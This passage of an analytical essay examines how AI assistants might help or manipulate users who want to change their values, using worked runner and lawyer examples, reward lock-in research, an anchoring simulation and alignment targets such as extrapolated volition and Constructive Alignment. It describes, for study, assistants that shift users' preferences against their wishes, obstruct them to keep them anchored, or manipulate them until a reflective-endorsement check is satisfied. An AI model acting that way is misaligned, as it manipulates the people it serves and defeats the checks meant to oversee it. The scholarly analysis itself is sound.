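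Existing training methods loosely resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training a language model on human ratings resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. But raters often judge conversations they took no part in, so any pressure to persuade applies to them before it applies to users. The ratings also come from many people in many conditions, and the mixture may not match any condition a real person could be in.

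### Ten evenings with the runner

Suppose the runner moves his runs to the evening, where they compete with television. For ten evenings, the assistant can either get him to run or let him watch television. At present he gives an evening of television 5 points and an evening of running 2. If he changes, he will give television 3 and running 8. Suppose also, far too optimistically, that two runs are enough to change him, so the new scores apply from the third evening.

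| Whose scores count | Ten evenings of television | Ten evenings of running |
|---|---|---|
| The present self's (initial) | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Each evening's own self's (real-time) | 10 × 5 = 50 | 2 × 2 + 8 × 8 = 68 |
| The last evening's self's (final) | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 8 = 80 |
| The changed self's, whatever happens | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 8 = 80 |

If the assistant judges by the man's initial preferences, television wins by 50 to 20, so it doesn't help him. If it judges by his real-time preferences, running wins by 68 to 50. Running would also win for a man who had never mentioned it, even though the result looks like the answer this man wanted. The result also depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. Television wins by 15 to 12 over three evenings, the two tie at 20 over four, and running wins over five or more.

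Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases with two reward functions, where a particular action permanently changes the person and chance plays no part. If the changed person's long-run average score can exceed any average available without the change, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always cause the change. The runner's averages are 8 and 5, so the result applies to him.

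By his final preferences, running wins 80 to 50. The 80 includes 8 points for each of the first two runs, although he hated them at the time.

Under the myopic objective, the assistant compares 5 points for television with 2 for running on the first evening, chooses television, and does the same every evening after that. The natural-shifts and constrained objectives also favour television, because his preferences would stay the same without intervention. The privileged objective gives whichever answer its designers chose. Unambiguous desirability rules out the change because the present self would lose 30 points, even though the changed self would gain 50. Running less often wouldn't help, since the present self loses 3 points with each run.

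Under five of the eight objectives, the assistant therefore leaves him on the sofa. Under the two that clearly help, it would give the same help even if he had asked it to leave him alone.

The same numbers could describe gambling instead of running. Suppose a man rates an evening of television 5 and an evening of betting 2, but after two evenings of betting he would rate them 3 and 8. The totals are the same as in the running example, so an assistant that maximised real-time or final reward would turn him into a gambler. Most people would want it to help the runner and leave the second man alone, but no rule that uses only these numbers can do both.

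Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories, but many people would side with the energetic Diana and not with the converted Bob. Carroll and colleagues consider the objection that a good enough description of the two cases would capture the difference, and answer that collecting all that information from people, as numbers, would be very hard in practice. This seems right in general, but in the runner's case one missing fact is easy to collect because he typed it.

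A chatbot today would very likely just answer his message with some tips, because raters tend to approve of answers that do what the user asked. The trouble arises when a system optimises one person's scores over weeks. An assistant that remembers its users and tries to keep them satisfied comes much closer to doing this than a chatbot answering a single question.

### Where the request went

The table records the runner's opinion of television and running before and after the change, but omits his wish to go from one opinion to the other. This is because a reward function in a DR-MDP scores a state, an action and the next state, so it can't score a move from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues list this among the limits of their model and suggest that later versions might let reward functions evaluate such moves.

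Raising the present self's rating of each run from 2 to, say, 6 would not capture his hope that running will change him. Ten runs would then score 60, so his initial preferences would favour helping, but the score would be the same whether or not he changed. An assistant could earn all 60 points by getting him through ten more runs that he hated.

A better repair gives the present self a single bonus of 40 points for becoming a runner. By his initial preferences, running then scores 60 (20 + 40) and television scores 50, so the assistant should help. The changed self still prefers running, by 80 to 30. Both selves now rate running above inaction, so unambiguous desirability also allows the assistant to help, as it did for Taylor. The man who never asked to become a gambler gets no bonus, so the two cases are no longer equivalent.

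The bonus doesn't fit the paper's definition, because it depends on θ both before and after the step. Appendix A.5 of the paper discusses a closely related idea, which is to treat θ as part of the state and use one reward function that takes it into account. The appendix gives two readings. On the first, each step counts as the person rates it at the time, which is the real-time objective again, with all its faults. On the second, the new function doesn't specify which self should rate each step, so someone still has to choose. Someone has to make the same choice about the 40 points, because they come from the man who wants to change, and the man he becomes might give the change 100 points or none.

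A designer could also put the bonus into the overall objective, which can depend on a person's whole history, including each change in θ. But the bonus would then reflect the designer's opinion of that person becoming a runner.

The bonus creates another problem. The present self wants to become a runner but still prefers television on any given evening. By his scores, the best plan is to run twice, collect the bonus, and watch television for the other eight evenings. That scores 4 + 40 + 40 = 84, compared with 60 for running every evening. The assistant would therefore teach him to love running and then have him watch television instead. Unambiguous desirability doesn't prevent this, because the changed self gives the plan 40 points, which is still more than the 30 for inaction.

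He asked to enjoy running, so it makes more sense to reward the runs he enjoys. If the present self gives an extra 5 points to each run after the change, ten runs still score 20 + 40 = 60, but two runs followed by television score only 44. Both versions are reasonable translations of "I want to become someone who enjoys running", but one would leave him worse off than he expected. An assistant that had to turn his message into numbers would do well to ask him which he meant.

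The size of the bonus matters too, because his initial preferences favour helping if it is above 30 points and television if it is below. Nobody knows how to measure whether his wish is worth 29 points or 31. Frankfurt's willing addict could also claim a bonus for reviving his craving, just as the runner can for learning to enjoy running. An assistant that earned points whenever a user's wish to change came true would also have a reason to encourage wishes that are easy to grant.

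*Constructive Alignment* treats people's wishes about how AI may change them as limits on which policies a system may use, rather than as points in a score. One advantage is that a system can't make up for breaking a limit by satisfying people more in other ways. A limit could stop the assistant from turning an unwilling man into a gambler. It would do less for the runner, who wants active help as well as protection from harm.

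### Lock-in

The initial objective does worse than fail to help. It leads to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, where a system keeps a person unnaturally at one reward function while that person interacts with it. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which usually refers to whole societies.

In their example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn what he likes at the start and train it to maximise that over long conversations. If he begins by endorsing some unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

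The appendix has a more active case, in which a robot helps a human player in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. The player can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups on plates, and doing either job makes the player like it more. Suppose the player starts out caring only about delivering soups and comes near the onions. Putting one in a pot would raise the team's score, but it would also make the player like that job more, which would mean fewer deliveries later. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences should therefore block the player from reaching the onions.

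The assistant could give the runner's present self the same sort of help. Suppose he sets out one evening without encouragement. Each run lowers his present self's score by 3 points, and after two runs he will want to run every evening. An assistant that follows his initial preferences does best to talk him out of the first run, perhaps by mentioning the weather.

Relearning his preferences every month might not fix this, because if the assistant has kept him on the sofa, he will again say that he prefers television. The problem is worst in Bob's case. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, and later recovered by chance, the best policy by those initial preferences would be to turn him back into one.

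An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can also change that person in a way nobody wanted, and then ignore their complaints. Derek's initial self wants him to be a poet, but becoming one turns him into someone who hates it. The assistant would keep encouraging him to write even though he rates every further day as a poet at −10.

### A simulation of anchoring

An assistant can slow people down without obstructing them. In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated a milder effect, in which each assistant pulls its user back a little towards the user's earlier values.

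The simulation has 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. A user's values are a point on 60 scales, 40 concerning society as a whole and 20 concerning local groups. Another point on the same scales marks the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. This point drifts by 0.002 at each of 10,000 steps, and in some runs it also jumps. Each user's values drift at random and also move towards the neighbours' values, the values that suit current conditions, and the assistant's picture of the user.

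The assistant updates its picture with a moving average:

new picture = (1 − λ) × old picture + λ × the user's current values

If λ is low, the picture goes out of date. The strength of the assistant's pull is α. The researchers call it "alignment strength" but acknowledge that it could also count as a type of AI influence.

Users fell further behind and did worse as the pull got stronger. For one user facing steady drift, the researchers also derived the exact lag in steps, (α + λ) / (λ × w), where α is the strength of the pull, λ is how quickly the picture is updated, and w is how quickly the user learns from current conditions. At the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 with no pull from the assistant and 120 with α at 0.5. The researchers proved that the total error rises with every increase in α, so under the model's assumptions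 any fixed pull adds error. Updating the picture faster by raising λ to 0.5 cuts the default lag from 40 steps to 24.

Sudden jumps had a similar effect. After a large one, users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) did badly at first and then recovered quickly, but those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted for the rest of the 150-step run. They also kept using their assistants heavily, because people in the model use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values, and the two still matched even though both were out of date. The researchers call this a trust trap. A real user might take the match as proof that the assistant understands them.

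Part of the main result is built into the model, since a pull towards the past will slow any movement away from it. The more useful findings are that the speed of updating matters so much, and that users who have fallen behind may have no reason to leave. The researchers also assume that the drift is always in a good direction, though they accept that anchoring could protect people when it isn't, for example if a society were losing respect for human rights. They propose weakening the pull whenever a user's values are far from the ones that suit current conditions. A real assistant can't measure that distance directly and would have to rely on a substitute.

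Nobody in the simulation asks to change, but we can imagine the lawyer in it, moving towards a fixed point she has chosen. In the model, the assistant's picture of her would gradually catch up and the pull would fade, so she would get there eventually. Outside the model, she might give up first. An assistant that remembered years of conversations about promotion could keep suggesting networking events throughout her first term of teaching, and she might take this as a sign that she was fooling herself.

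### Change or noise

An assistant that updates its picture of the user quickly has the opposite problem, because it may follow changes that mean nothing. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral judgements vary over days. They showed participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description gave eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

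Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 pairs each within two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to see which facts seemed to matter to them. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less that person's two models matched, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

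This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained AI models on participants' choices and compared the 147 people who were steady on both measures with the 153 who were unsteady on both. Models trained on one person at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unsteady group. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had an error rate 5 points higher in that group, but it did worse than the personal models for every group.

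A higher error rate doesn't show that anyone's values changed, since random answers are also hard to predict. Some of the repeated pairs also came up twice in the same session, and few people change their moral outlook in half an hour. Predictions for the unsteady group got worse as time passed after training, which is better evidence of real change. The decline was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Even so, the whole study lasted only days, and the participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions.

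The researchers found it hard to tell legitimate changes from noise, even with all this data. The steadier participants tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. If they were working out what they cared about, an AI system should follow their later answers, but if they were getting tired, it should probably follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell which happened from people's choices alone and need to collect their reasons as well.

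A request for value change supplies some of the missing information, because it includes the direction of the change and often a reason for it. Suppose the runner asks for help and then watches television three evenings in a row. If the assistant learns only from his choices, it will treat those evenings as evidence that he prefers television and may stop mentioning running. If it also keeps a record of his request, it can ask whether he is tired or has changed his mind.

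## Alignment targets that allow values to change

An assistant with a record of the runner's request would not mistake three lazy evenings for a change of mind, but it would still need a standard for judging whether its help was good. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several alignment targets to replace a person's present preferences. The lawyer's wish to care less about status and more about teaching is a good test of these targets, because it is more than a matter of taste and harms nobody else.

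### A better-informed lawyer

The smallest fix is for the assistant to serve the preferences the lawyer would have if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. She may not know what local teachers earn, how much of the job is paperwork, or whether her firm would let her work four days a week. The assistant would find out, tell her, and help with whatever she then preferred. This would be useful, but two lawyers could know the same facts about schools and law firms and still disagree about how much status matters.

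Philosophers have developed a more demanding version. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. Peter Railton's 1986 formula defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he considered his situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. The better-informed person acts as an adviser, which avoids a problem with defining people's good as whatever they would want if they knew everything. Someone going to a film has good reason to look up the times, but a version of them who knew everything would not want to.

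This fits the lawyer's request well, since she too is asking what to want. Her adviser would be a version of herself who knows exactly what it is like to make partner and to teach a bored class. The assistant should help her care more about teaching if this adviser would want her to, and otherwise tell her why the adviser would not.

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. crazy88 and the co-author explain that he assumes, like Paul, that people can judge some lives only by living them. He also assumes that living one life can leave a person unable to live another without bias. The adviser would have to spend twenty years as a partner and twenty as a teacher, and the first life would bias her experience of the second. Sobel thought the most plausible solution was amnesia, where the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next,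 and gets all her memories back at the end. But if she no longer cares about promotions, remembering the thrill of one isn't the same as feeling it, so she may still misjudge that life. The process might also drive her mad. If we insist that she stays sane, we may be describing someone too unlike the lawyer to speak for her.

The lawyer would also have more than one adviser. The ideal version of her at thirty-five might disagree with the one at sixty, which again raises the problem of weighing earlier and later selves. And an adviser used to perfect knowledge might see the real lawyer's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

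Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person may have no reason to listen to such an adviser. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, describes someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser has to feel sympathy for the friends to understand how much this hurts them. But if the person lacks that sympathy, the adviser's wishes may not move them, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self would love it. Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate very different lives and still have a personality of her own. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and one of "resolute obtuseness", the adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that she would have no basis for preferring either.

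Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and suggests a lower standard, on which full information means everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that these theories can't deal with the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among their motives. An adviser would therefore have to take into account the lawyer's wish to be a different sort of person, which a reward function would leave out.

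Sobel himself later defended the general practice of consulting informed desires. The philosopher David Enoch had objected that if desires determine what is good for someone, there seems to be no correct answer for better information to reveal. People check a watch's battery, he argued, because there is a correct time for the watch to show. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel answered that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. He compared it to a careful ice cream tasting, in which people cleanse their palates so that each flavour gets a fair trial. Similarly, the lawyer could avoid making up her mind in the week a rival is promoted.

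But tasting peach ice cream doesn't change which flavours someone likes, whereas a year of teaching might change what the lawyer cares about. So the comparison supports only a modest version of the target, such as what she would want on a calm day, with her facts right, after a term of evening classes. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several ways to improve on a person's actual judgement, including giving them all the relevant information, removing their biases, and holding a debate and vote among different perspectives. These could give the lawyer different answers, so even the modest version requires someone to choose a method.

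### Extrapolating what she wishes she were

The best-known AI version of the ideal adviser is meant for humanity as a whole. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. The same idea can apply to one person.

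This target allows for value change because it includes the clause about the people we wish we were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred really wants. For the lawyer, the assistant would work out what she would want if she cared as little about status as she wishes to, and help her with that.

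Making Friedman's obedient wife more like the person she wishes she were would make her even more obedient. Yudkowsky's extrapolation partly addresses this problem because it also adds knowledge. In his example, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy, and his wish to be free of hatred counts partly because it would grow stronger even after he learned that such beings are a myth. An assistant could ask whether the wife's wish would survive if she learned how she acquired it, and whether the lawyer would still want to change if she found out that she was only short of sleep. This helps when a wish depends on a false belief, but some wishes have deeper causes.

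Yudkowsky also describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread means that the result is unpredictable, for example if the lawyer's future depends on which school happens to hire her. Muddle means that the person's wants contradict each other, as they would if she missed her pupils while at the firm and missed the firm while teaching. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. When spread or muddle is too high, the AI shouldn't guess. Distant future selves should also have more power to warn against something than to recommend it. The assistant should therefore warn her if it predicts that she would regret resigning before she had qualified. But it shouldn't steer her towards joining a silent religious order because it predicts that she would one day want to, for reasons she couldn't now follow.

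crazy88 and the co-author ask whether Sobel's objections also defeat extrapolation for a single person. They think it is less vulnerable than Railton's formula, because its job is to help an AI learn roughly what is good for someone and not to define it. They suggest a parliament, based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. The AI simulates versions of the person who developed along different paths, and these vote and trade with one another. The lawyer's parliament might include a contented partner, a tired headteacher and someone who left both jobs to open a bakery. No member needs to live several lives, so none needs amnesia, and voting settles their disagreements.

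But the result depends on who is in the parliament. If most of the paths would drive a person insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". Three partners and one teacher would give the lawyer different advice from three teachers and one partner, so choosing members raises Pettigrew's problem of choosing weights. No member would have lived all the lives being compared, and accurate simulations might have moral claims of their own. An assistant today has only the lawyer's messages to work from, so its parliament would be a set of digital twins, which are no more reliable in a group than alone.

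Yudkowsky's more practical advice is that a helpful human shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky didn't apply this rule to an all-powerful genie. He thought a genie that explained why Fred's wish was disastrous and then granted it anyway would not be helping him. An assistant advising the lawyer is much more like a human friend than a genie.

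### What the role of assistant requires

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put ideal advisers or extrapolated volition into practice. They propose that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. For a general-purpose assistant, the target is the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that current training already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about what makes a good assistant.

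Under alignment targets that allow values to change, a good assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without deciding for them which is best. It respects the values behind a request, which can matter more than the request itself. It lets those values grow and change, including by the person's own choice, without manipulating or restricting them. Because it works within a society, it also takes other people's values into account.

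The role therefore gives the assistant a reason to help the lawyer, since she is changing her values by choice. It should help her try teaching and examine what she likes about status, but it shouldn't tell her that teaching is a nobler life or keep steering her back to promotions because she used to ask about them. The duty to respect her values is harder to apply, because status is still one of them. An assistant that put her long-standing values above her latest request might preserve the ambition she is trying to lose. It would make more sense to treat the request as evidence of which values she now stands by.

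A critic could say that this target assumes what it needs to explain. The assistant should allow acceptable change and avoid manipulation, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate change. The assistant's role is also new. A secretary would book the evening class and keep quiet about the lawyer's values, a careers adviser would ask about them, and an old friend might tell her that she'd be bored by Christmas. Each is helpful by the standards of their relationship to her, but the word "assistant" doesn't settle which one an AI should resemble.

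The best reply is that people can agree on a norm without deriving it from a definition. Doctors and patients had to work out what informed consent requires, and they are still revising it. A public process could decide, for example, that an assistant may help users change their values when they ask but may not initiate the change. Such a process must consider whose judgement counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that majority judgements can miss harms that most people don't notice, and suggest giving more weight to the people a system is most likely to harm. For requests like the lawyer's, these would include people who tried to change their values with an assistant's help and regretted it.

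### Limits on the path of change

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, tries to write such limits as mathematics. The model has five variables at each time t:

- x_t is the state of the world, such as the lawyer's job and the vacancies at nearby schools.
- θ_t is her preferences, in layers that run from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values.
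- b_t is her beliefs about the world, such as what she thinks teachers earn.
- a_t is what the assistant does, such as suggesting a class.
- m_t is the design of the interaction, such as how the assistant frames her options.

Together these determine the probabilities of her next circumstances, preferences and beliefs. A trajectory, written τ (tau), is a whole history of the five, ending at time T. The assistant tries to improve her well-being over the trajectory, as best it can estimate it, using only policies that stay within five limits.

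The limit on inner conflict uses a measure, D_coh, of how strongly the layers of her preferences disagree in her current situation s_t, which combines x_t and b_t:

J_coh(τ) = Σ γ^t × D_coh(θ_t, s_t), summed from t = 0 to T

Here γ is a number up to 1 that can make later conflict count for less, and the total must not exceed a tolerance, ε_coh. Suppose the lawyer's ambition and her wish to teach now produce 4 points of conflict a month. If she changes, the conflict rises to 7 for three months, while she gives up things she still wants, and then falls to 1. With γ = 1, the conflict over a year adds up to 12 × 4 = 48 points if she stays as she is and 3 × 7 + 9 × 1 = 30 if she changes. A tolerance of 40 would therefore permit the change but not staying as she is. But over the first three months, changing produces 21 points and staying produces 12, so a short horizon could rule out the change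 she asked for.

The formula also gives the same score whichever layer changes. If the assistant talked her out of wanting to teach and her conflict immediately fell to 1, the year's score would be only 12. Kanwal and Tran clearly don't intend this. In their example, someone takes on more work to support a family but ends up neglecting the family, and the goal should change to fit the commitment. The formula would have to include that preference for the deeper layer.

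The limit called reflective endorsement concerns whether she would approve of the trajectory afterwards:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

D_refl measures how dissatisfied she would be with what happened, judged by θ_T, her preferences at the end. It must stay within a tolerance, ε_refl. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points. An assistant that helps her change halfway may leave her fond of teaching but wistful about her old salary, with 3 points of regret, so it fails. An assistant that works on her until she can't remember what she saw in the law leaves her with no regret, so it passes. It would also pass if it ignored her request and made her devoted to the firm. Complete manipulation can therefore score better than honest help that leaves some doubts, because a thorough enough change also changes the preferences she uses to judge it.

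Harman's warning about later gladness applies fully here, because the assistant can itself produce the gladness that would count as the user's endorsement of the change. Kanwal and Tran mention that endorsement could cover a period rather than a single moment, but this helps only if the period begins before the change is complete. The other three limits may help more.

Bounded influence compares her expected preferences under the assistant's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

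Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d is a measure of distance and E means the average over possible trajectories. The sum of these gaps must not exceed a budget, B, and no single gap may exceed δ_max. This restrains self-approving change, since a policy that moves her too far from the baseline fails even if she is pleased with the result. But it restrains the change she asked for just as much. If her gap grows by 1 point a month until it reaches 5 and then stays there, the total is 50 after one year and 110 after two. The total keeps growing after she stops changing, so any lasting change will exceed the budget if the horizon is long enough. In the formula, δ_max limits how far she may be from the baseline at any time, even if she took years to get there, although the paper presents it as a limit on speed.

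Using averages creates another gap. A policy equally likely to make her obsessed with status or indifferent to it could leave her average preferences unchanged, and so use none of the budget.

A different baseline could answer the complaint that the limit blocks welcome change. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. If the lawyer's baseline were the life she would have after a good careers adviser helped her become a teacher, she could change a great deal and still stay close to it. But then the choice of baseline decides which changes count as influence. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that comparing someone's life with what it would be without intervention is not enough when that life already contains harm, as it does for the woman whose family bars her from working.

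Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error in the beliefs that shape her preferences doesn't grow. It would stop the assistant from telling her that every partner at the firm is miserable. But it covers only factual mistakes, not moral disagreements, so it would still let the assistant change her preferences through praise or habit, as long as everything it told her was true.

The last limit, empowerment, has no formula. The less certain the assistant is about what the user wants, the more it should protect her ability to choose later, including by changing her mind. This is the best protection against a change that would remove all her doubts, and it would favour taking an evening class over resigning from a job. Its weakness is that it applies least when the assistant is confident about what she wants, which may be the case once the assistant has thoroughly converted her.

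The five limits together would block many bad policies, but none of them requires that the person wanted the change. It would help to require approval under θ_0, her preferences at the start, as well as under θ_T. The lawyer's request would count as approval under θ_0, which a scheme to keep her at the firm would lack. The requirement would still be hard to apply to changes she couldn't foresee. Kanwal and Tran also offer their formulas as a starting point and deliberately leave open the tolerances an assistant would have to set.

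### A map of wiser values

The lawyer could also learn from what other people think about moving from one value to another. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a record of such judgements, which they call a moral graph.

They define a value by what someone pays attention to when choosing, provided the attention isn't just a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second check expresses a value. They call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. This might be because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances the old one with other concerns.

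They tried the method with 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and politics. Each person chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed participants about what the answer should take into account and summarised their values on cards. Participants then judged whether some values were wiser than others, and each judgement that a majority shared became a link in the graph.

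The result had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop of circular judgements. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which ranks a value higher if the values it beat had themselves beaten others. "Informed Autonomy", the value mentioned most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose in this ranking as more people took part. It fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

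If a graph covered careers, an assistant could look for links from values like the lawyer's. It might find that many people think someone becomes wiser when they move from wanting to be admired to wanting to do admirable work. The lawyer may recognise this as what she was looking for, and notice that some legal work would satisfy it too. If most people thought her change made someone less wise, the assistant could tell her and ask what they had missed.

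The links have a serious weakness, however, because they are based on fictional people rather than real people who changed their values. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a character moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the character in each had become wiser. The prompts told GPT-4 to make the moves look like plausible gains, so the votes may partly measure how well it tells a story. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest using real accounts from users' conversations instead.

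Accounts from people who had actually changed would bring back the problem of self-approval. The participants in this study had not been through the changes they judged, so they had no new values of their own to defend, but they may not have known what the new life was like. A better record would combine both kinds of judge and include people who changed and later changed back. A graph of what most people consider wise is also a poor guide for someone with unusual values, and the lawyer didn't ask to live by the majority's values.

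When participants looked at cards written for all three questions, they chose those written for a different question about as often as those written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent). The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that some of the cards are so agreeable that they suit almost any question.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, among other things, accepting a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one from the person's own point of view. The new value might correct an error or omission, or clarify when each of two conflicting values should come first. For example, respect for the listener can clarify when to be honest and when to be tactful. They hope this test will distinguish growth from drift and manipulation, and they imagine assistants that help users clarify and look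 after their values. If someone said they wanted to live healthily, such an assistant might find out that they cared more about energy and joy than about test results.

The lawyer could probably pass this test by explaining what her pursuit of status had led her to overlook. The runner would struggle, because learning to enjoy running wouldn't correct an error. The unbeliever could describe faith as correcting an omission only once she believed there was something she had left out. The test suits changes that a person can explain in terms of their current values, which are the changes that worry us least. Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical", and one of their open questions is how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

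### What an assistant could know

A target is useful only if an assistant can learn enough to aim at it, and the six targets differ greatly in what the assistant would need to know.

| Target | What the assistant needs to know about the lawyer | Could it find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | Which facts she lacks, and what she would want once she had them | Mostly, by telling her and asking again |
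| Ideal adviser | What she would advise after living both lives | No, because she can't live both |
| Extrapolated volition | How her wishes would develop with more knowledge and time | Only for short steps that she can confirm |
| Role-based norms | What she is asking for, what she wants to keep, and whether anyone is pressing her | Largely, by asking, though pressure can stay hidden |
| Limits on the path | Her preferences at every layer, now and later, and what they would have been under the baseline | Roughly for now, and hardly at all for the baseline |
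| Moral graph | What she pays attention to when she chooses, and in which situations | Fairly well, by interviewing her, but the verdict on it comes from other people |

The ideal adviser would give the most definite answer to the lawyer's request, but it is the one target an assistant has no way to consult. The role-based target is the easiest to act on, since the assistant can learn most of what it needs from her messages or by asking her. But the assistant can't use it to determine whether she will be better off as a teacher. An assistant that follows this target will sometimes help people make changes that an ideal adviser would have warned them against, without the assistant or the people knowing it.

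The other targets can still improve the assistant's help. The assistant can correct her facts, suggest a trial term, and show her what people who made the same change thought of it later, including those who went back to the law. Before she begins, it can ask her what would make her think the change had gone wrong. She might say losing touch with her old colleagues, or starting to despise them. If the assistant shows her this answer a year later, she can judge the change by a standard she set before the change had most of its influence on her.

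## Whether to defer, question or resist

An assistant that asks the lawyer what would make her regret the change is already questioning her request. She could fairly object that it interviewed her instead of helping. A relative worried about her mortgage might complain that the assistant should have talked her out of the change. Each reaction has an argument behind it, and the arguments have different weaknesses.

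### The argument for deferring

The case for helping as asked has three premises:

1. Adults may decide matters within their own lives.
2. A person's character is one of those matters.
3. A request to change it speaks for the person who makes it.

If all three are true, the assistant should help, whatever anyone else thinks of the new values.

One objection to the first premise is that a right to decide isn't a right to assistance. An adult may climb a cliff without a rope, but her friends don't have to drive her there. This is correct, so the argument also needs a premise about what assistants are for, which is easy to supply. A general-purpose assistant will write a wedding speech for a couple who met last month and plan a solo trip across a desert, so it would need a special reason to refuse help with a person's character.

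A matter stops being someone's own business when it wrongs other people, and merely affecting them isn't enough. Nearly everything adults decide for themselves affects somebody. A son who takes a job abroad changes his parents' old age, but the decision is still his. This answers the objection to the second premise that other people have to live with someone's character, as the manager's staff live with his and any children the unbeliever has will grow up with hers. The premise therefore holds in five of the six cases, while the manager's remains open.

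Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Watson argued that the wish to change is one more desire among the rest. It may also come from a single bad night. A defender can answer that the request is still better evidence of what the person wants than an assistant's guess or a record of past choices.

A bolder answer is that a request can be a decision as well as evidence. Better evidence could outweigh the lawyer's request if it were only evidence, but if it is a decision, the assistant may tell her she is making a mistake and the choice remains hers. People treat a restaurant order as a decision, so a waiter brings the steak even if he suspects the customer would prefer the fish. They treat a despairing message at three in the morning mostly as evidence of the sender's state of mind. Requests for value change fall somewhere between, depending on how settled the person is, and an assistant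 can rarely tell that from one message.

### Asking first

The argument for questioning also rests on respect for choice, because respecting a choice means respecting it as the person's own. Requests to change values are more likely than most to reflect something else, such as family pressure, a bad week or a false belief. An assistant should ask, since a brief question or two can often reveal this.

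Medical ethics has a useful account of what questioning a user could involve. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel distinguished doctors by how they treat a patient's values. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best and encourages the patient to agree. An informative doctor takes the patient's values as settled, supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice. An interpretive doctor assumes that the patient may be unsure what she values and helps her work it out, as a counsellor would. A deliberative doctor also discusses which health-related values are worth having, as a teacher or friend would, and tries to persuade her without coercing her.

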